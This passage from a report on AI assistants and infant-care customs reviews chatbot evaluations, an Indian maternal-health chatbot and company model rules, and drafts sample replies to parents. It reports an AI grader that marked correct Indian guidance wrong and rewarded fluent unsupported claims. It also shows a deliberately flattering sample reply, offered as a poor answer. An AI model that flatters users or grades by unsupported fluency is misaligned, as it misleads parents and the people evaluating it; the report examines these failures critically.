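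Other studies also rely on common questions. *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about breastfeeding concerns, cites an evaluation of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on 50 frequently asked questions. The answers were generally of high quality and reliable, but required a fairly high reading level. The same paper mentions a comparison of advice for mothers leaving hospital, in which AI gave more comprehensive general information than nurses, but people were still needed to make the advice individual and practical. A fixed list of common questions largely misses this individual advice. Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, covered more of it in a test in China that included 30 questions based on guidelines and consultations with 120 women who had recently given birth. The women rated the replies without knowing which model had written them.

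Answers about customs and beliefs are harder to score, because guidelines often don't mention these topics. Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Perplexity 17 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth, including common Indian myths. They had four doctors answer the same questions, rather than using a guideline as a key, and used software to measure how closely the assistants' text resembled the doctors'. ChatGPT's answers were the easiest to read, at about the level of an American 13-year-old. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* concludes that ChatGPT's answers were accurate and culturally sensitive.

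The measurements don't support that conclusion. The highest-scoring assistant averaged 0.206 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (very similar). The scores also don't show whether the advice was good or bad. Two doctors can give the same advice in different words, while "A newborn can have honey" and "A newborn can't have honey" share nearly every word, even though the first is dangerous advice. All three assistants matched one of the four doctors much less than they matched the other three. That doctor may have disagreed with colleagues or just written differently, and text similarity can't distinguish the two.

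*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. It used 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or European Union regulators had authorised, in English and 20 other languages. Seven models classified each claim as supported by the evidence or not, and the study scored their answers against the regulators' decisions. The models were correct 96% to 97% of the time in English and 88% to 90% in Persian. Accuracy in Hindi was also towards the lower end.

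Every claim in that test was authorised, so a model that replied "supported" to everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would also accept a false claim about a colic remedy. The models were somewhat less likely to agree with a true statement in Hindi than in English. Garg and Fetzer also acknowledge that their data exclude culture-specific remedies, which make up most of what a grandmother might recommend. Their second dataset contained 9,088 true and false health claims, mostly from the United States, and the models got between 28% and 44% of them wrong. Several of the seven models were small, and all are now old, so current assistants probably make fewer mistakes.

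### A chatbot limited to chosen guidance

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by building an assistant for one country and giving it that country's documents. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain et al., 2026) describes such a system for India. Carnegie Mellon University in the United States built it with a health technology company, a public health nonprofit and an Indian hospital. The company already sent weekly pregnancy messages over WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese, and 1,500 to 3,000 people joined each month. The team tested the new system on 781 users' questions that the existing service couldn't answer.

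A message goes through two main stages. The first, triage, sorts messages by urgency before the language model writes anything. Software checks whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a recent birth or a newborn, then looks for danger signs by matching fixed word patterns and comparing the message with 22 descriptions of emergencies. "Baby has fever and is not feeding" counts as an immediate emergency, and the user gets a reply that experts wrote in advance. A message about a breast infection with fever gets a reply advising care the same day.

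If triage finds nothing urgent, the system searches a collection of Indian guidelines and WHO materials that the partners chose, using both exact words and similar meanings, and ranks the passages it finds. GPT-4-Turbo then writes an answer based on those passages. It is instructed not to diagnose or prescribe, and to state uncertainty when the passages don't settle the question. It can still refer the user to urgent care if triage missed something.

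The partners wrote 150 test cases to check the triage, 90 of them urgent. The system caught 78 of the 90 and raised a false alarm in nine of the other 60. It missed two of the 45 immediate emergencies and ten of the 45 cases that needed care that day. These are decent results for simple software, but when a message doesn't indicate whom it concerns and the platform has no record, the software by default treats it as being about a pregnant woman. The rules class a high fever as a same-day problem in pregnancy and as an emergency in the first weeks of life, so a father who writes only "fever since morning" about his newborn could get the less urgent reply.

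To compare versions of the system, the team had another AI model, Gemini Pro, grade the answers to all 781 questions from 1 (best) to 3.

| Version | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor triage | 1.52 | 1.63 |
| Triage only | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Documents only | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| Documents and triage | 1.39 | 1.74 |

Adding documents alone didn't make the answers more correct. The grader found that this version often strayed from the passages it had retrieved. This is consistent with Ping and colleagues' finding that a model can have the verified answer in its instructions and still abandon it. The full system gave the most correct but least complete answers. Jha and colleagues credit the triage stage for much of the improvement, but only 17 of the 781 questions triggered a prewritten reply. Even if each of those had gone from the worst grade to the best, the average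 would have risen by only 0.04. Something else probably differed between the versions, such as the instructions for writing ordinary answers.

The grader also had a country bias. In early rounds it agreed with the human experts only 68% of the time, partly because it marked guidance specific to India as incorrect. It also gave low scores to honest answers of "I don't know" and high scores to fluent but unsupported claims. Agreement improved after the team gave the grader the retrieved passages and instructed it to check answers against those rather than its own knowledge. Other AI models used to score infant-care advice outside the United States could likewise mark down assistants for correct local advice.

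Three medical professionals also reviewed 59 answers, some from versions without the documents. They found serious factual problems in two and no serious safety problems, though with so few answers the true rate of safety problems could be as high as 6%. In one of the two, the system reassured a woman about her stage of pregnancy without knowing how many weeks pregnant she was. It assumed a fact it hadn't been given, much as Gemini seems to have assumed a country. The partners have since begun a small pilot with real users, whose questions may differ from those in the old collection.

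### A chatbot limited to government sources

The US government's chatbot, America.gov, also restricts its sources. The White House launched it on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that its developers built it with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. Its health answers cite agencies, including the CDC, that report to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. On launch day, Kennedy said AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's, and suggested it might contradict experts who recommend vaccines.

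Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, she reports that it got some right and some wrong. Her test shows that limiting a chatbot to official sources doesn't guarantee correct answers. However, one doctor's questions at launch can't establish an error rate, and infant-care customs were not among her main subjects.

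Both projects rely on vetted documents but choose them differently. For the Indian project, a hospital and a public health nonprofit helped select guidance on one subject, and medical experts compared the answers with what they would want a patient to hear. America.gov covers everything the federal government does, and a document qualifies because an agency published it. If an agency's leaders change a page for political reasons, the chatbot can quote the new page accurately and still mislead a parent.

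The operator can also change what the chatbot will discuss. At first, America.gov contradicted some of President Trump's claims, including the false one that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions but continued to rebut other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The reported changes concerned politics, not health, but a parent could not easily notice a similar change to advice about vaccines or infant formula.

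Limiting an assistant strictly to government sources would also hide some disagreements among doctors. If the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed with the CDC, a parent would hear only the CDC's position. But an assistant with a wider range of sources would still have to choose between them. For example, a German chatbot restricted to the national register of medical guidelines would find two different ages for starting solid food.

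## How an assistant should reply

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should treat users and anyone else their answers affect. The rules are general, so developers still have to work out how they apply when, for example, a grandmother wants to give a baby honey, which medical guidance advises against.

### What the developers' rules imply

OpenAI revised its rules, called the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the new version: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency (people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves), and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, and acknowledges that the company's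 models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

By default, an assistant should approach questions objectively. A user can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. A mother who mentions that her family has always given babies honey hasn't asked for an argument in favour of honey. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also tells Claude, Anthropic's model, to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic's standard on white lies is stricter than most people's, as Mowshowitz discusses in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Claude therefore shouldn't praise honey as a remedy to soften the news that a baby can't have it.

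OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since replaced, told models to answer plainly, without "false neutrality", where no valid opposing view exists. That instruction fits questions about giving honey to infants. But the same passage told models not to condemn a practice wholesale or try to persuade the user. A model that took this literally could explain infant botulism but couldn't urge a mother not to give her baby honey.

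The 2025 version also told models to leave definitive medical advice to licensed professionals. Anthropic puts more weight on the harm caution can do. In a passage quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it says it wants Claude to give real information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". For honey, both approaches should lead to the same reply, because the rule is public and no doctor needs to examine the baby first. However, a baby with severe eczema needs to see a doctor before trying peanut.

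OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to leave decisions to the user. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that lets the model point out overlooked consequences but warns it against privately deciding what someone really wants. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' decisions "within their own life and purview". Infant feeding only partly fits that description, because it is within a parent's purview but concerns the baby's life rather than the parent's own.

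*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an example in the new Model Spec in which a user who once asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to the report, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception rather than refuse or simply order the cake. An assistant could put a similar question to a mother who wanted to give only breast milk and now asks how much water to give. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the mother would be choosing for her baby rather than for herself.

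OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both protect people other than the user. OpenAI tells its model to consider people who appear in a task or rely on the result. Anthropic tells Claude to consider the wellbeing of people it isn't acting for, such as the other party in a negotiation. A baby can't object the way that party can, so the assistant has to raise the baby's interests itself. It still has to judge how much risk to the baby outweighs a parent's choice.

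The rules help least with cultural differences. The 2025 version called for respectful context about less familiar traditions. Its example was a question about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explained why communities value these councils and what critics object to, while a bad one said that modern courts should replace them. But a mother planning tahnik for tomorrow needs a recommendation as well as a fair description. The 2026 version tells the model to follow relevant social and professional norms, which conflict when a family's custom is to give newborns honey and professional norms forbid it. The rule about minimising harm settles that case, but when a custom is nearly harmless, the instruction to follow norms could support either side.

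Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Honey and a grandmother's prayer are easy cases. Sharing a bed is hard because the risk is small, the experts disagree, and the person at risk isn't the one deciding. Developers can supply some of the missing guidance themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

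OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health advice published in 2025, gives some idea of what the company rewards in practice. It contains 5,000 conversations, and doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria. One of its seven themes, global health, rewards replies that fit local diseases, resources and ways of getting care. Another rewards asking for missing information that would change the answer. Because doctors wrote the criteria in advance, the AI model that scores replies has less room to mark correct local advice as wrong, as the grader in the Indian project did. But the doctors still had to decide which answer deserved the points. If national authorities disagree, rewarding "local context" doesn't settle whether a reply should mention the other country's view.

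### Whose answer to give

A developer could have the assistant handle every infant-care question the same way, by following the user's national authority, following WHO, reporting the disagreement, or deferring to the family.

An assistant that follows the national authority will usually give a parent the same advice as her health visitor, so she won't have to choose between them. The advice will also usually suit local conditions. But two sisters with equally healthy babies, one in Leeds and one in Seattle, would get opposite answers about sharing a bed with the baby, although living in a different country doesn't change the risk. If either asked how dangerous it was, an assistant that gave only her own country's view would leave out something important. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, withholding facts that would materially change a user's understanding was a form of lying. Following the national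 authority also gives no answer where a country has two current guidelines, as Germany does on solid food.

WHO's advice is the same everywhere, so an assistant that follows it doesn't have to guess where a family lives. The advice also accounts for homes without safe water, which a European society may overlook. But WHO writes mainly for governments rather than parents, and its answer about giving babies water in hot weather doesn't cover the English mother's bottle-fed two-month-old.

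Reporting the disagreement lets a parent apply the reasons for each view to her own home. It also protects her trust, since she won't feel misled if a doctor later gives her the other view. But it is hardest on exhausted parents. Someone who has slept for three hours wants to know what to do, and a list of five organisations lets her pick whichever one agrees with her relatives. An assistant can reduce this problem by adding a default, such as waiting until 26 weeks if the parents have no preference.

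The best argument for deferring to the family is that relatives know the baby, will live with the result and may value a custom for reasons that medicine doesn't measure. A company in California also has little standing to decide how families in Nigeria raise their children. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly says that the company would be judging morality very broadly if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society.

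Because an infant can't consent, a custom's value to the adults can't by itself justify a serious risk to the baby. This doesn't prove that doctors should decide, since the baby can't consent to their advice either and somebody has to choose. The baby also has an interest in belonging to a family that welcomes it, which is a reason to keep the rite but change the ingredient. The lack of consent matters much less for a few drops of licensed gripe water, because they do so little harm.

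Family members may also disagree with each other. A mother often asks an assistant because she and her mother-in-law want different things, so deferring to "the family" could just mean siding with whoever has more power at home.

The right policy for each question depends on how bad the harm could be, whether the authorities agree, and what the family would lose by following the advice.

### When to be firm

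Severity alone doesn't explain why authorities are stricter about honey than about bed-sharing. In the United States, about 40 babies per million get infant botulism. Most of them haven't eaten honey, and most survive. Among babies who regularly share a bed without known hazards, there may be an extra 48 to 136 deaths per million, on the estimates given earlier. Babies who eat honey presumably have a higher risk of botulism than average, but nobody has measured that risk well, so it can't be ranked against the risk from bed-sharing.

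The larger difference is in what the family gives up. A baby loses nothing by going without honey, and a family that wants something sweet for tahnik can use date. Giving up the shared bed can mean less sleep and harder night feeds, and may lead an exhausted parent to doze off on a sofa. An assistant should therefore be firm when a practice could cause serious harm, the authorities agree, and the family gives up little by avoiding it.

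When authorities disagree, the assistant's reply should depend on why. If they are applying the same principle to different settings, the assistant should find out which setting the family is in and then give one answer. For example, a family without safe water should wait until six months to start solid food. If experts interpret the same evidence differently, as they do on bed-sharing, the assistant should give the range of their views, say how large the risk seems to be, and let the parents choose.

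An assistant should not question a custom that couldn't plausibly hurt the baby, even if there is no evidence that the custom works. If a father asks how to whisper the call to prayer to his newborn, the assistant should tell him how, without commenting on whether science supports it.

The assistant should also consider how quickly a harm acts, because a family can correct a slow one. If daily sips of water lead a baby to drink less milk, a health worker may notice when weighing the baby and help the mother change course. Sleeping on a sofa with a parent can kill a baby in one night, before anyone can give advice. So if a mother asks about gripe water and mentions that she keeps dozing off with her son on the sofa, the assistant should warn her about the sofa even though she didn't ask. A one-sentence warning is consistent with OpenAI's new rule against turning a request for help into an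 unwanted lecture.

| Practice | Main harm and its speed | Do authorities agree? | Reason for disagreement | Substitute | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water for a breastfed baby under six months | Infection or less milk, over days or weeks; seizures after large amounts, sometimes within hours | Yes, against | None | More breastfeeds | Firm |
| Water for a formula-fed baby in hot weather | Low sodium after large amounts, sometimes within hours | No | The NHS allows a little but gives no reason | An extra milk feed | Explain the range |
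| Gripe water | Usually none; contamination can cause illness within days | No | Recipes and licensing differ | Holding, rocking or a warm bath | Check age and label, then explain |
| Solid food at 17 to 26 weeks | Infection within days, mainly where water is unsafe | No | Different settings, and different weight on infection, iron and allergy | Breast milk or formula until 26 weeks | Depends on the home |
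| Honey before 12 months | Paralysis, over days or weeks; rare | Yes, against | None | Date paste for tahnik | Firm |
| Dung or soil on the cord | Sepsis or tetanus, within days | Yes, against | None | Dry care, or chlorhexidine where health workers advise it | Firm |
| Sleeping with a baby on a sofa, after drinking or beside a smoker | Death in a single night | Yes, against | None | A cot | Firm |
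| Sharing a bed without known hazards | Death in a single night; very rare | No | Conflicting studies, and different views of what families do when told not to | A cot, or a basket such as the wahakura | Explain the range |
| A prayer or an elder's blessing | None, unless the first feed has to wait | No medical objection | None | None needed | Leave it alone |

The replies in the table assume a healthy baby born at term. Parents of a premature baby need firmer advice on bed-sharing and a health worker's view on solids.

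### The order of a reply

A reply about a custom can follow this order:

1. Deal with urgent signs. If the parent mentions a newborn who won't feed, tell her to get medical care now and leave the custom for later. Otherwise a sentence listing the danger signs is enough, and a question that has nothing to do with illness may not need one.
2. Establish the facts that change the answer. These are usually the baby's age, how the baby is fed and whether the birth was early, and the parent has often given them already.
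3. Answer the question directly. "No, she doesn't need water" is clearer than "Experts generally recommend caution."
4. Give the main reason, in words the parent could repeat to someone else.
5. Offer something to do instead that serves the purpose of the custom.
6. If a relative is involved, suggest what to say to her.

Nobody seems to have tested this order in a trial. Urgent signs come first because a frightened or tired parent may stop reading after two lines. The answer comes before the reason because weak evidence from vaccine conversations slightly favours a clear recommendation. The words for relatives matter because a mother may agree with the advice and still have to explain it to her mother-in-law.

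### Water for a two-month-old in Kano

Suppose a mother in Kano, in northern Nigeria, writes that it is 40°C and her two-month-old daughter is breastfed. Her mother-in-law says the baby is thirsty and must have water. An assistant could reply:

> If she is unusually sleepy, has a fever, is feeding poorly or has far fewer wet nappies than normal, she needs to be seen at a clinic now. If not, she doesn't need water, even in this heat, because breast milk is mostly water. You can feed her whenever she seems thirsty, and you should drink plenty yourself. Giving her water can cause diarrhoea, and it fills her up so she takes less milk. Your mother-in-law may remember nurses recommending water, because many once did. You could tell her, "The advice has changed. When the baby is thirsty I'll feed her, and it would help me if you brought me a cup of water each time." Has she already had any water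 or formula, and if so, how much? Once I know, I'll tell you what to watch for.

The mother has said how old the baby is and how she is fed, so the assistant can answer first and ask its one question at the end. It asks because some mothers describe a baby as breastfed when she also drinks water or formula. The reply doesn't mention low blood sodium, a risk that depends on how much water the baby drinks, but the mother's answer will show whether it is a concern.

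The sentence about nurses works like the context-aware note from the Bangalore study. It also lets the grandmother change her mind without having to feel she was foolish. Asking her to bring water gives her a part in the feed, in the spirit of the Senegalese project that enlisted grandmothers. The reply doesn't cite WHO because the mother didn't ask for a source, but the assistant can name it if she does.

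She lives in Kano, but the answer for a breastfed baby would be the same in London. Location does affect which reason the assistant should give first. If a family can't be sure its water is safe, that reason is diarrhoea.

Now suppose the mother replies that her mother-in-law raised seven children on water and gives it whenever she herself is at the market. She has added no fact that makes water safer, so the advice shouldn't change. But she has explained why the first reply won't be enough:

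> Your mother-in-law may never have seen water harm a baby, because most babies cope with a little. I would still give none. Could you take the baby with you, or come home for feeds? If she won't stop, a spoonful of boiled, cooled water after a feed is much less risky than a bottle of it.

The advice about the spoonful is risk reduction, which means making a practice safer for a family that will continue it. The assistant doesn't give this advice until the mother says she can't stop the baby from being given water, because she might have taken it as permission if it had come in the first reply.

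A reply can get the medicine right and still be poor:

> The custom of giving water to infants under six months is dangerous. It can cause gastrointestinal infection and hyponatraemia, and it can reduce lactation. WHO and UNICEF recommend exclusive breastfeeding for six months. Your mother-in-law needs to know about these risks, and I recommend consulting a paediatrician before making any decisions about your child's health.

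This reply lectures the mother about a custom she was already questioning, and blames her culture for it even though health workers helped to spread it. It tells her to educate a woman who may have more say in the house than she does, using words the mother would have to look up. It doesn't explain what to do for a thirsty baby or which signs of danger to watch for. It also refers her to a specialist for a question it has already answered.

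### Solid food at 20 weeks in Stuttgart

An Indian father in Stuttgart, Germany, writes that his son is 20 weeks old, breastfed, born on time and growing well. The paediatrician says they can start solid food. The father's mother, who is visiting from Pune, says her clinic always told parents to wait for six months. The boy has begun chewing his fists, so the father would like to start. An assistant could reply:

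> Both ages are reasonable for a healthy baby if you have clean water and a kitchen. If he has severe eczema, it's best to talk to the paediatrician first, because when and how he gets peanut matters more for him. You can start now if he holds his head steady and swallows purée instead of pushing it out. Chewing his fists doesn't show that he's ready. If you have no strong preference, I'd wait until 26 weeks, which fits both German and Indian advice, but no later. Guidelines differ partly because waiting protects against stomach infections, mostly where water is unsafe, while starting earlier may help prevent food allergies. No trial has settled whether 20 weeks is better than 26. At either age, it's best to keep breastfeeding and include smooth lentils, meat or a cereal with added iron. You could tell your mother, "Your clinic and our doctor follow different guidelines, and both are reasonable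 for him. Would you help us choose his first food?"

This reply has no list of danger signs because nothing in the message suggests illness. It gives a range, plus a default for a father who doesn't want to weigh infection against allergy. It leaves out Germany's conflicting guidelines, but if the father asks why another German page gives different advice, the assistant should tell him about both guidelines.

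The reply should depend on the family's home in Stuttgart, the baby's readiness and the different official advice his grandmother has heard. The family's Indian background matters very little here. An assistant that assumed an Indian grandmother would be the one pushing early porridge would have confused the two sides of the family's argument.

Here is a reply that flatters the father:

> What a thoughtful father you are! You know your son better than any guideline, and he's clearly telling you he's ready. You can trust your instincts and start today. Your mother is cautious because she loves him, but times have changed.

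Since 20 weeks is an acceptable age, this advice might do no harm. But its reasoning doesn't depend on the baby's age, so it would sound just as convincing for a 12-week-old, who is too young by every guideline discussed here. It treats fist-chewing as a sign of readiness because the father did. It is also wrong about the grandmother, because her government still advises waiting until six months.

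### Objections to this approach

An assistant that explains a range of views may be accused of false balance, which means presenting a weak position as the equal of a strong one. It shouldn't present a grandmother's belief in honey as one side of a medical debate. It should include a dispute only if a national authority or professional society defends each side, and it should then say how good the evidence is. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI similarly asked for attention to each view in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Those two measures can conflict. For example, WHO's advice on solids is widely accepted but is based on low-certainty evidence.

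If an assistant tells parents that experts disagree about bed-sharing, some who would have used a cot may share a bed instead, and a few of their babies could die. But a parent who hears only "never" may not learn how to make an unplanned night of bed-sharing safer. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Recommending a cot for the early months while explaining the disagreement is a cautious compromise.

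Asking about customs can also turn into stereotyping. An assistant that sees a Muslim name and warns about honey has guessed the family's religion and then guessed what that religion requires. OpenAI's new rules help here because they require the model to separate what a user said from what the model inferred. The assistant should change its advice to drink plenty if the mother in Kano says she is fasting for Ramadan, but it shouldn't assume she is fasting because of where she lives.

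But waiting for parents to raise a custom is also risky, because many families don't mention these practices to health workers. An assistant could ask every parent preparing for a birth the same neutral question, whether anyone plans to give the baby something before the first milk feed. This would identify plans to give honey in Punjab or sugar water elsewhere, without the assistant guessing who follows which custom. Families who plan nothing of the kind would get an extra line in the reply, which seems a minor drawback.

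The most practical objection is that all these questions delay the advice. If one in ten of the remaining parents gave up at each question, about 41 in 100 would have left without an answer after five questions. Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but an assistant doesn't always need to ask for a missing fact. If a mother asks whether her baby can have water without giving the baby's age, the assistant can say that a breastfed baby under six months needs none and that an older baby who eats solid food can have sips.

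When one fact is missing, the assistant can answer for each possibility. With two unknown facts, each with two possible values, there are already four cases, and the reply becomes hard to follow. The assistant should then ask about the fact that makes the most difference to safety and, while it waits, give whatever advice holds in every case. For example, it can't say much about a bottle of gripe water without knowing the ingredients. But while the parent looks for the label, it can tell her not to give any to a baby under a month old, and to get medical care if the baby has a fever or refuses feeds.
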